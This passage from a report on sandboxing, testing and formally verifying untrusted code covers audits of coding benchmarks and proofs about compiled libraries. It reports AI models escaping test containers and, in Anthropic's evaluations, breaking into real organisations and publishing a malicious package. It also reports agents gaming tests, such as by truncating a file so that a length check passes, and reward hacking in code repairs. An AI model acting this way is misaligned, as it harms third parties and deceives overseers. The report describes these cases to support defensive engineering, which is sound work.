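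*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) reports that large providers typically use gVisor or small virtual machines to isolate code, while many open-source tools rely on standard Docker containers. Language models have escaped from weakly configured containers in tests. Rashidi found that researchers have almost never compared isolation designs on a shared benchmark, so the case for the stronger methods rests more on how they work than on measured escape rates.

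### A default configuration for an unknown program

Unless a program has a documented need for more, a sensible starting point is a small virtual machine or gVisor with these settings:

- **Network:** none, including the organisation's internal network.
- **Credentials:** no passwords, access keys or login tokens in files or settings, and no administrator account.
- **Files:** read-only inputs, plus one temporary folder with a size limit. For the housing function, the inputs should be invented applicants.
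- **Resources:** limits on elapsed time, processor time, memory, number of processes and size of the output. The city's specification already sets ten minutes and 1 GB.
- **Clean-up:** a fresh environment for every run, which the software deletes afterwards.

The evaluator should run outside the sandbox. Wu and colleagues ran their agents without network access, then ran the hidden tests in a separate container, copying in only the files the agents were allowed to edit. Passing results out as plain text is also safer. Redefining the length of a list, as the AlphaEvolve program did, would have had no effect if the evaluator had rebuilt an ordinary list from text and counted the items itself.

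Engineers must then check that these settings are in force. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a failure during exercises in which Claude models had to break into a fictional company's computers. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at an outside testing partner had left the connection open. The models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. In one case, a model published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems ran it.

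Anthropic found the incidents in July 2026 by reviewing about 141,000 test runs, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment through a previously unknown flaw. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had noticed the intrusion. The review missed some runs with internet access, and Anthropic later found a fourth incident from January, so the misconfiguration had gone unnoticed for about six months.

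Anthropic believes the four incidents were configuration failures that would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. In its September assessment, it also faults the models for disregarding evidence that the systems were real and pursuing their tasks recklessly. In a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so the access was not a misconfiguration (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

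Anthropic concluded that checking every internet path before the tests and monitoring the logs during them would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The city can do the same on a small scale. Before running an unknown function, an engineer can start a harmless program in the same sandbox, have it try to reach an outside address, read a protected file and exceed the memory limit, and confirm that every attempt fails.

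Even a perfect sandbox only limits the damage a program can do while it runs there. It doesn't show whether the output is right or fair, or whether acting on it will harm someone. If the housing function gives too low a priority to a family that has waited 256 months, the harm comes later, when a housing officer uses that priority to decide who gets aid.

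## Testing and what passing tests shows

A sandbox makes it reasonably safe to run an unknown program, so engineers can check whether its outputs are right. Every test needs an input and an oracle, which is a means of judging the result. The main testing methods differ in where the input and the oracle come from.

### Example tests

An example test pairs one input with the output that a person expects. *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a function that returns the largest number in a list, with a test that checks that the list −1, −5, −3 gives −1. Such tests are easy to write and read, and they suit cases where somebody knows the answer. The city could check that the housing function returns a priority for an applicant without a postcode, but it can't write many tests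 of exact priorities because it has no oracle for them.

Programs often fail at the edges of a range, so testers choose inputs at and next to the limits. The city's specification allows waits of 0 to 1,200 months, but testing those two values doesn't reveal the fault in the eight-bit counter. The counter turns 1,200 months into 176, which still earns the applicant substantial credit, so the resulting priority looks plausible. Testers should also try the limits of the computer's number formats, such as 255 and 256.

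### Property-based tests

A property-based test checks a general statement on many generated inputs. If pre(x) means that the input x is valid, f(x) is the program's output and P is the property, the test looks for exceptions to the claim that

for every x, if pre(x), then P(x, f(x)).

There are usually too many inputs to try them all, so a generator draws a sample of valid ones and an oracle checks P on each. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes Hypothesis, a Python library that does this. The library draws 100 inputs by default. When one fails, it searches for a smaller input that still fails, a process called shrinking.

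Whoever writes the test has to supply the property and the generator. The test gives false alarms if the generator produces invalid applicants, and it misses faults if the generator leaves out unusual ones. The property can also be too weak. If the city checked only that every priority is a whole number from 0 to 100, the function with the eight-bit counter would pass on any number of applicants.

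Example tests and property-based tests can find different faults. Tanaka and colleagues took 16 programming problems whose standard solutions had known faults in unusual cases, and had Claude Sonnet 4 write both kinds of test. Each kind found 11 of the faults, and together they found 13. The property-based tests were better at exposing solutions that were too slow, while the example tests were better at exposing particular special cases. Sixteen faults are too few to establish a pattern. The researchers also first removed any incorrect tests, which is harder to do without a correct program.

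### Metamorphic tests

A metamorphic test changes an input in a known way and checks how the output changes, so it works without such an oracle. The city's rule that a longer wait never lowers the priority becomes a short test in Hypothesis:

```python
@given(income=integers(0, 100_000), size=integers(1, 20),
       postcode=sampled_from(POSTCODES),
       v=integers(0, 1200), w=integers(0, 1200))
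def test_longer_wait(income, size, postcode, v, w):
    v, w = sorted([v, w])
    assert (priority(income, size, v, postcode)
            <= priority(income, size, w, postcode))
```

Suppose the faulty function adds one point for each full year that it counts. An applicant gets 21 points for waiting 255 months and none for waiting 256, so testing that pair reveals the fault. A tester who has never thought about 256 is also likely to find it, because about 42% of pairs break the rule if the generator draws both waits evenly from the allowed range. Shrinking might then reduce the failing pair to waits of 12 and 256 months, and many programmers would recognise 256 as the number of values a byte can hold.

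Whether the test reveals the fault depends on which change it makes. If it instead added one month to each real applicant's wait, it would reveal the fault only for people who had waited exactly 255 months, or who were at one of the later points where the counter returns to zero.

Metamorphic tests miss any fault that preserves the relation. A function that ignored waiting time would pass this test. Testers can also use this technique to check for bias by changing a protected attribute or a proxy for one.

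### Comparison with a trusted program

When a simple, slow program can compute what a fast one should, differential testing runs both on the same inputs and treats any difference as a possible fault. In one test that Naziri and colleagues describe, the fast program averages numbers across groups of processors, and a standard numerical library calculates the same averages for comparison.

The city has no trusted program for deciding who needs help most, but it can check the arithmetic. An engineer could copy the winning function's formula into a plain version whose whole numbers have no size limit, and run both versions on the same applicants. The two versions would agree up to 255 months and differ at 256. This comparison can't reveal a fault in the formula itself, such as neglect of certain postcodes, because the copy would have the same fault.

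When testers have no single program they trust, they can use the majority answer among several. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, used this method to check the official tests of AtCoder, a programming-contest site. Coding agents wrote up to 50 inputs for each of 106 problems, and the expected output was the majority answer among eight human solutions that AtCoder had accepted. The inputs from one agent exposed faults in 589 of 20,375 accepted submissions, or 2.9%. But the majority was sometimes wrong, and the researchers withdrew 125 other findings after comparing the eight solutions with a larger pool. A vote among language models can also be wrong. In 15 of 1,795 cases on another contest site, several models gave the same wrong answer and would have outvoted the correct human solutions.

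Programs by different human teams can also fail on the same inputs. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli) describes an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. Versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that some inputs are harder than others. If one version fails on an input, the input is probably hard, so the next version is more likely to fail on it too.

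### Fuzzing

A fuzzer runs a program on large numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and checks for crashes, endless loops and memory errors. Many fuzzers also record which branches of the code each input reaches, and make new inputs from those that reached a new branch. The tester needs a way to run the program automatically, but doesn't need to know the correct outputs.

In the city's system, the code that reads application forms is a good target for fuzzing. A fuzzer could send it forms with missing postcodes, negative waits and incomes with 10,000 digits. Under the specification, an applicant with no postcode still gets a priority and other invalid forms go to an officer, so any crash is a fault. A fuzzer that looks only for crashes would miss the problem with the eight-bit counter, which produces a wrong priority without crashing the program.

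Naziri and colleagues compared fuzzers with a coding agent that writes property-based tests. On two compilers, two specialised fuzzers found 23 and 4 crashes. The agent found 4, none of which the fuzzers had found. Across ten widely used programs, maintainers confirmed 65 new bugs revealed by the agent's tests. Most of the bugs the agent found were wrong results rather than crashes. It took most of its properties from the programs' documentation, so it could check whether each feature did what it was supposed to do.

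### Mutation testing

A program can also pass because the tests are weak. One common measure of a test suite is coverage, the share of the program's lines or branches that the tests execute. But a test can execute a line without checking its result. Mutation testing measures whether the tests would notice a fault:

1. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small change, such as a minus sign in place of a plus. These copies are the mutants.
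2. It runs the whole test suite on each mutant.
3. The mutation score is the share of mutants that fail at least one test. Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test can catch them, and someone may have to identify these by hand.

A mutant of the housing function, meaning a copy with a deliberate change, might ignore household size. It could still meet every requirement in the city's table, which covers waiting and income but not how household size should affect priority. If the mutant passed the tests, it would reveal this gap in both the tests and the specification.

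*CodeAssay* (2026), a collection of programming tasks for evaluating models, reports mutation scores because coverage is only weakly related to a suite's ability to find faults. Before the collection's release, reviewers showed that 59 of its test suites accepted a wrong program. *TensorBench* (2026) found that some agents' work contained empty tests, which pass whatever the program does. Mutation testing would expose these too, but it is less useful for finding a missing feature because it works by altering existing code.

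### How much a run of passes shows

Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of the cases it meets in use. The chance that it passes n independent tests drawn from those cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with n passes, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If an algorithm passes n randomly chosen test cases without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 such tests without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the algorithm fails on no more than about 0.3% of cases.

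Such a test could easily miss the fault in the eight-bit counter. Suppose that one case in 5,000 has a wait of 256 months or more, and that the oracle would detect the wrong priority. The chance that n tests find the fault is then 1 − (1 − 1/5,000)ⁿ.

| Number of tests | Upper bound if all pass | Chance of finding the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 18% |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 63% |
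| 15,000 | 0.02% | 95% |

A thousand random tests would probably miss a fault that the metamorphic test finds almost immediately. But the metamorphic test's pass and fail counts can't be turned into a failure rate, because it chooses waits that are rare among real applicants.

The 3/n bound is valid only if the tests resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that the same software can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another because its inputs differ. If the city leaves old paper applications out of the tests, it may exclude many of the people who have waited longest. The tests must also be independent. Ten thousand cases made by slightly altering the records of 100 applicants provide much less information than records from 10,000 different applicants.

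For a failure rate measured in testing to hold after deployment, the program's use must also stay the same. If a housing-list program fails once an applicant has waited 256 months, its failure rate can rise without any change to the code, because an applicant who has waited 250 months today will reach 256 in half a year. The rate is also an average, so it doesn't show that all the failures fall on the applicants who have waited longest.

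The city must choose the program before it runs the tests. If it tests 50 finalists and deploys one that passes everything, any of them could have passed by luck. A bound that allows for this is (3 + ln 50)/n, or about 6.9/n, more than twice the 3/n bound for a single program chosen in advance. If the city repairs a fault, it should start the count again, since the repair may have introduced another.

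### A branch that one rare value triggers

Random testing finds a fault only as often as it draws an input that triggers it. Suppose the housing function contained this line:

```python
if income == 73219 and months == 41: return 0
```

With incomes in whole dollars, the specification allows about 120 million combinations of income and waiting time. If the test generator is equally likely to draw each one, it needs about 360 million tests for a 95% chance of drawing the one that triggers the branch. If the branch instead depended on one value of a 64-bit number, a computer running a million random tests a second would need more than 500,000 years on average to trigger it.

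A program can work for an income of $73,218 and fail for $73,219, so passing a test on one value doesn't show that it will work on nearby values. An engineer who knows that a beam can hold ten tonnes, by contrast, can reasonably expect it to hold nine. Littlewood and Strigini give this lack of continuity in software as one of the main reasons it is hard to validate.

A branch like this need not be malicious, since a function that memorised 100 past applicants during the search could contain 100 such branches. The best defence is to look at the code. A branch coverage report would show that the condition was not true in any test, and a reviewer could then read that line. Line coverage isn't enough, because checking the condition counts as running the line. A solver like the one Blain and Noiseux used on arithmetic faults can also work out which inputs satisfy a simple condition. Some conditions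 are too complicated for a solver, such as one that compares a cryptographic hash of a large input with a stored number.

### Why testing can't establish very low failure rates

A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 may be acceptable for some programs, but not for one that flies an aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini quote a requirement of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour for civil aircraft. They calculate that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. By the rule of three, showing that a program meets this requirement would take 3 billion hours of failure-free testing, or more than 340,000 years.

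Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system has a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, testers would wait 1.14 million years on average to see one failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the wait to 114 years.

Littlewood and Strigini also ask what someone with no other information should believe after a program has run for t₀ hours without failing. Under their assumptions, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is

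t₀ / (t₀ + t).

Judged by that test alone, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing. Other evidence, such as experience with very similar systems, could justify more confidence, but most of the confidence would then come from that evidence rather than from the test.

Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns, because the faults that occur most often tend to show up first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the estimated average time between failures was 289 units after 40 failures and 1,054 after 130. It grew less than fourfold, but this took nearly twelve times as much testing. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

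Running several versions and taking a majority vote doesn't remove the problem. If three versions each failed independently once in a million runs, two or more would fail together only about three times in a trillion. But the Knight and Leveson experiment gives good reason to doubt that failures are independent. Butler and Finelli argue that measuring how often versions fail together would take as much testing as measuring the failure rate of a single very reliable program.

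They allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from 1.14 million years to 16 days. The housing function doesn't qualify. A computer could run it millions of times in a day, but the city doesn't have millions of realistic applicants, and it would need a verdict on every output.

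These arguments concern extremely low failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini accept that testing can often give accurate estimates for less strict reliability targets. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measuring software reliability helps to reduce risk and is possible in at least one meaningful case, though it is unlikely to be practical in every case.

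### Audits of programs that passed their tests

Researchers have measured how often model-written programs pass a benchmark's tests but fail a stricter check. Such audits date back to EvalPlus, which expanded the tests of a widely used benchmark 80-fold in 2023 (*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, 2026). Recent benchmarks give an agent a whole software project and a requested change, then run a fixed set of tests on the result.

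*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the recent audits, examined 4,487 runs in which agents based on Claude Opus, GPT and Gemini models had passed the tests of five benchmarks. For each run, an auditing agent based on GPT-5.5 listed the task's requirements, looked for any that the program might violate, and wrote tests for them. Each new test had to pass on the benchmark's reference solution and fail on the program under audit. A second agent then checked that the task required the behaviour being tested.

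| Benchmark | Runs that had passed | Share that failed a new test |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% |
| All five | 4,487 | 34.4% |

After the audit, the share of all attempts counted as successful fell from 50.6% to 33.2%. DeepSWE and SWE-Marathon had the highest failure rates, even though their designers wrote the tests to avoid this weakness. In one task, a program had to produce a compressed file smaller than another. The agent's program cut the end off the file whenever it was too large. The official test compared only the lengths, so it passed a file that nobody could decompress.

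The 34.4% figure depends on judgements about what each task required. Yao and colleagues also ran a less intensive audit on three of the benchmarks, reusing each new test on other programs for the same task. The full audit agreed with only about half of the failures that the less intensive one reported. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to vague task descriptions, and found at least one ambiguous requirement in 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks. An earlier audit, *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), found incorrect programs among those that had passed all the developers' tests. But when its researchers reviewed programs that behaved differently from the reference solution, they could confirm only 28.6% as incorrect, according to Yao and colleagues.

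Seeing the program it was testing helped the auditing agent. On the same three benchmarks, SWE-ABS, a tool that adds tests before seeing any agent's program, caught only 9.9% of the runs that the full audit rejected. Konstantinou and colleagues found that their models wrote weaker tests after seeing faulty code. But Yao and colleagues had a reference solution to check each test's expected result, so their auditor could use the program's code to decide what to test without relying on it for the right answer. The city has no reference solution for its housing function, so an auditor there would have to rely on the specification and on housing officers.

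Tests can accept incorrect programs or reject correct ones. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. It removed 33 mainly because their tests were inadequate. One of these tasks was to add a cache, which stores data for reuse, but the tests could accept a version that never stored or returned anything. In 141 other tasks, the main problem was that the tests required something the instructions didn't mention, so they could reject a correct program. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the original tasks were broken. Its human reviewers chose inadequate coverage as the most common problem in 9.4% of tasks, while its agent-assisted review gave a figure of 4.1%.

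Stronger tests do not always change the overall result much. After the repairs to CodeAssay, its tests made about 50% more checks, yet the models' average score went from 91.0% to 91.2%. The repairs also dealt with tests that required unstated behaviour, which may have offset the effect of the stricter checks.

Human reviewers apply standards that tests leave out. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 model-written changes, most of which had passed the benchmark's tests, and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes. After allowing for this strictness, METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of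 the model-written changes that had passed the tests.

Some of those rejections were for poor style, and others were because the changes broke other code or failed to fix the original problem. The agents had no chance to respond to criticism, as human contributors normally would. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better.

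## Proving that the code meets its specification

A formal proof can show that code meets its specification for every allowed input, whereas a thousand passing tests can still miss a branch that runs only for one particular income. The proof treats the inputs as unknowns, as in algebra, and software checks each step, so nobody has to trust the person or model that wrote the proof.

### A proof about waiting time

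Suppose again that the housing function gives one point for each full year of waiting, and that it counts the years by repeatedly subtracting 12 months. Here is that calculation in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier:

```dafny
method WaitingPoints(months: int) returns (points: int)
  requires 0 <= months <= 1200
  ensures 12 * points <= months < 12 * points + 12
{
  points := 0;
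  var left := months;
  while left >= 12
    invariant months == 12 * points + left && left >= 0
    decreases left
  {
    left := left - 12;
    points := points + 1;
  }
}
```

In a program proof, the input condition is the precondition (the `requires` line) and the output condition is the postcondition (the `ensures` line). For a wait of 30 months, the only output that satisfies the postcondition is 2 points, because 24 ≤ 30 < 36.

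The loop runs a different number of times for different applicants. To cover them all, the proof uses a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the first pass and after each one. Here, the invariant is that the months already turned into points and the months left over add up to the original wait, and that the months left over are never negative.

From the code and these annotations, the verifier generates verification conditions, which are statements of logic and arithmetic with no code in them. It handles assignments by substitution, so after one pass `left - 12` takes the place of `left` and `points + 1` takes the place of `points`. With *m* for the months waited, *p* for the points and *r* for the months left, the conditions are:

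1. **Start:** if 0 ≤ m ≤ 1,200, then m = 12·0 + m and m ≥ 0.
2. **Each pass:** if m = 12p + r and r ≥ 12, then m = 12(p + 1) + (r − 12) and r − 12 ≥ 0.
3. **End:** if m = 12p + r and 0 ≤ r < 12, then 12p ≤ m < 12p + 12.
4. **Termination:** each pass makes r smaller, and r never falls below 0, so the loop must stop.

The verifier sends the negation of each condition to an SMT solver, which looks for values that satisfy it. If the solver proves that there are none, the condition holds for all values. A solver settles these four conditions almost at once.

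The city's rule that a longer wait never lowers the priority compares two applicants, so it takes one more step. Let v ≤ w be two waits, and suppose that the longer one earned fewer points. Points are whole numbers, so p(w) + 1 ≤ p(v). The postcondition then gives

w < 12·p(w) + 12 ≤ 12·p(v) ≤ v,

which contradicts v ≤ w. A longer wait therefore never earns fewer points. If the function adds these points to an amount that doesn't depend on waiting time, and caps the total at 100, neither operation can reverse the order of two applicants, so the rule holds for the priority as well. This argument uses only the postcondition. An engineer could replace the loop with a single division and would have to prove only the postcondition again.

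### Where the eight-bit counter stops the proof

The faulty function keeps only eight bits of the waiting time. In the Dafny version, the second line of the body becomes `var left := months % 256`, where `%` gives the remainder after division. The start condition now requires m = m mod 256, which is false for every wait of 256 months or more. The solver finds such a value of m, and the verifier reports that the invariant might not hold when the loop begins.

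No invariant can make the proof succeed, because the rule is false for this program. Changing the invariant to m mod 256 = 12p + r, for example, satisfies all the loop's conditions, but they then establish a different postcondition, 12p ≤ m mod 256 < 12p + 12. The argument about two applicants no longer works, because waits of 255 and 256 months earn 21 points and 0. The proof can succeed only if someone weakens the rule or narrows the precondition to waits of at most 255 months, so the city has to check the specification separately.

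This method exposes the fault only if the verifier uses the same number format as the program. Dafny's `int` type has no upper limit, so a proof about the first version would be no evidence about a deployed program that stores the months in eight bits. Tools for existing code must therefore model its arithmetic. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents translate parts of CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, into the proof language Lean. The translations include the way unsigned numbers in C wrap round to zero. The work produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that can crash Python or corrupt its memory.

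Aeneas, which translates Rust programs into Lean, turns an arithmetic overflow into an explicit failure, so a proof has to show that no overflow can occur. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* that converting a number to another width also creates a condition on its range.

### Solvers and proof assistants

Dafny and Verus, a similar tool for Rust, rely on solvers. The programmer writes the specification and the code, and the solver tries to prove that the code meets the specification. According to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), users often still have to supply loop invariants and intermediate assertions, which requires knowledge of formal logic that most software developers don't have.

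Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) are proof assistants. A person or model builds the proof, usually with tactics, which are small programs that fill in routine steps. A compact program called the kernel then checks the finished proof. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes these tools as the most powerful and trustworthy in formal verification, but adds that even experts find the proofs slow to write. CompCert, a verified C compiler, illustrates the effort involved, since Dafny's article puts the compiler's proofs at eight times the length of its code.

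Dafny and Lean differ in what their users must trust. A Dafny proof is sound only if the verifier generates the right conditions and the solver checks them correctly, and both are large programs. Lean's kernel rejects any proof that contains a mistake, so users don't have to trust the tactic or language model that produced it.

Solver-based proofs can also be fragile. In a 2026 presentation, the developers of Lean recalled that minor code edits broke whole-program proofs that used the solver Z3. They have an interest in favouring Lean, but Leonardo de Moura created both tools and knew Z3's limits well. Labour used to be the main drawback of proof assistants such as Lean, but language models have greatly reduced it. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) estimates the average cost of verifying its Rust code at a few dollars per line.

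### Why no tool can decide every case

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If a tool could do this, someone could use it to write a program D that takes the text of any program, checks whether that program would stop when given its own text, and then does the opposite. Given its own text, D would stop if and only if it didn't stop, which is impossible, so the tool can't exist.

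The same limit applies to the city's rule. For any program Q, one can write a housing function that runs Q to the end and then returns lower priorities for longer waits. This function breaks the rule exactly when Q stops, because otherwise it never returns a priority. A tool that could check the rule for every possible function could therefore determine whether any given program stops. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this argument to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

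These theorems don't prevent tools from succeeding on most of the programs people write. They also assume that programs have unlimited memory. If a function has few enough possible inputs, testing all of them may replace a proof. For each postcode, the city's specification allows about 2.4 billion combinations of income, household size and waiting time. At a million combinations a second, a computer could compare every applicant with an identical one who had waited a month longer in about 40 minutes. If the function always gives the same output for the same input, that check covers every allowed case for the postcode, as a proof would. The check would take far too long if even one input could be any 64-bit value.

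### What a failed proof attempt shows

A proof can fail even though the program is right. Suppose the engineer leaves `left >= 0` out of the invariant. The solver then finds values that satisfy the rest of the invariant but break the postcondition, namely 5 months waited, 1 point and −7 months left. The real loop never reaches this state, because it subtracts 12 only when at least 12 months are left. The solver can't rule it out, because the invariant is its only description of what the loop has done so far. Strengthening the invariant with `left >= 0` fixes the proof without changing the program.

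A proof attempt can also fail because the solver runs out of time, the model can't find the argument, or the specification is wrong. If the solver found values that seem to break the specification, engineers can run the program on them to check whether it really does.

A prover can also try to prove that the property is false. EasyProver, built by Ganguly and colleagues at Amazon Web Services, accepts a proof of either a statement or its negation. If it finds neither, the attempt doesn't indicate which is true. An organisation that needs a proof before deployment still has to hold the program back, but it shouldn't record a bug.

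### How well models write proofs

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 12,504 formal specifications, each requiring code and a proof that the code met the specification. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The three groups contained different problems, so the gaps don't reflect the languages alone, but the order is consistent with how much of the proof an automated solver handles in each language.

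VeriContest, the collection of contest problems from May 2026, tested writing code separately from proving it correct. In scores quoted by Serbanuta and colleagues, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code in one attempt for 92.18% of the original tasks, but a proof that Verus accepted for only 13.95%. When it had to write the specification, code and proof from a description, it succeeded on 5.29%. The 97.5% given earlier for code appears to come from a later version of the benchmark.

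By October 2026, Serbanuta and colleagues had proofs for every problem. They translated the Rust programs and their specifications into 1,325 Lean theorems and gave these to Claude Opus 5.5 to prove. For example, one program reverses the digits of a 32-bit whole number and returns 0 if the result doesn't fit. Opus found the invariant that finishing the calculation from the current state always gives the expected answer. The benchmark's own proof, which Opus had never seen, uses essentially the same invariant. Opus's proof took about two minutes and 150 lines of Lean.

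A model could cheat on such a task by weakening the theorem or assuming what it has to prove. To prevent this, the system let Opus change only the proof. It rejected any submission that changed even one byte of the theorem or the translated code, or that relied on assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. The theorems are about the Lean translation, not the original Rust code, so the researchers also ran translated programs on 19,555 test cases. Every output matched that of the Rust original.

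They then tried cheaper models:

| Models | Task | Theorems proved | Recorded cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Whole benchmark | 1,325 of 1,325 | $1,792 |
| GPT-6 Luna, then Opus 5.5 where Luna failed | Whole benchmark | 1,325 of 1,325 | $643 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 at low effort | The 50 theorems that took Opus longest | 50 of 50 | $118 |

The second run cost somewhat more than recorded, because some sessions left no usage record. In a smaller comparison on ten theorems, the older Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none in 43 attempts, while Claude Haiku 5.5 proved all ten at every effort setting except the lowest.

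The 13.95% and 100% scores are not directly comparable, because GPT-5.5 had one attempt and Opus could test its drafts in Lean an unlimited number of times. The choice of Lean probably explains little of the gain, since Opus failed on only one of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs when Serbanuta and colleagues ran the benchmark's own Verus procedure on them.

EasyProver, which uses Claude Fable 5 without extra training, proved or refuted all 189 tasks in an existing benchmark called VERINA, but harder tasks remain. Its agents can pass parts of a proof to other agents, and more than 300 worked on some of the hardest proofs. Ganguly and colleagues then built AEGIS, a set of statements about Rust programs that models had written for contest problems. With 30 minutes for each statement, EasyProver proved 1,054 of a sample of 2,000 (52.7%). This figure may understate the share of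 true statements it can prove, because AEGIS includes some that are meant to be false. Much of the added difficulty comes from details that a mathematician would ignore, such as showing that no intermediate result overflows.

### Proofs about the compiled code of 123 libraries

A proof about source code does not cover the compiler, which translates the code into processor instructions and can introduce faults. Several projects have avoided this problem by proving properties of the compiled instructions.

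Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports the largest, a collaboration with the company Theorem that covered 123 open-source libraries. It reuses fuzz harnesses, the short programs that pass a fuzzer's random bytes to a library. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe the method:

1. A compiler combines the library and its harness into one program for RISC-V, an open processor design. It adds checks that turn invalid memory accesses and undefined operations into crashes.
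2. Software generates the theorem that this program never crashes, using formal models of the processor and of Linux. Nobody writes a specification by hand.
3. Claude writes a proof, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it repairs the library, and the software generates a new theorem for the repaired program.

The last step allows reward hacking, because a repair could prevent crashes by removing the library's functionality. The project therefore penalised repairs, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a repair affected, and logged and audited every repair.

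The theorem guarantees that the program ends normally on every input smaller than 64 MB, with no memory-safety violation or failed assertion. This holds however the modelled operating system responds and wherever it places the program's data in memory. The project proved this for 239 harnesses and found hundreds of bugs in the process, some of which appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives 600,000 lines as the typical proof length for a program of 18,000 instructions.

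For most programs, proving that the code cannot crash falls far short of proving that it is correct. A C version of the housing function with the eight-bit counter could pass a check for crashes, because C allows an unsigned counter to return to zero after reaching its maximum. Some harnesses also check results, for example that decompressing a compressed file restores the original, and the proof then covers those checks too. According to OpenNET, the project also proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, follows the published standard.

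The theorem also covers only the calls that the harness makes. Lim and colleagues give a constructed example in which a harness opens a file, reads from it once and closes it. The reading function limits each request to the size of the whole file instead of the part that remains. A single read from the start is therefore safe, and the theorem is true. But a program that reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte file reads 16 bytes of memory beyond the file's end. Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that make every legal sequence of calls, and have published them for 29 libraries. Proofs about these harnesses are harder because they must cover sequences of any length.

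Other stated limits come from the models of the hardware and operating system, which describe single-threaded RISC-V programs. Most personal computers and phones use other processors, so their copies of a library contain different instructions. Newer projects go beyond these models. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers the whole run of a Linux program on 64-bit x86, the processor design used in most desktop computers and servers. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) covers the small operating-system kernel xv6. With AI agents, the work took 102 days and produced about 1.6 million lines of proof for 6,657 lines of code. Lim and colleagues cite about 20 person-years for verifying an earlier kernel, seL4.

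### Proofs about Signal's encryption

In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used Google DeepMind's system of that name to address a more demanding property, the secrecy of messages. They applied it to libsignal, the code that encrypts messages in the Signal app. One agent writes specifications in Lean under human guidance. Other agents write the proofs, and the system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel verifies it against the approved specification.

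The proofs establish that the compiled code provides forward secrecy (someone who steals the current keys still can't read earlier messages) and post-compromise security (the conversation becomes secret again after an attacker has had temporary access to a device). They also cover authentication and the secrecy of the initial key exchange. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe the proofs as the first to connect such guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used cryptographic protocol.

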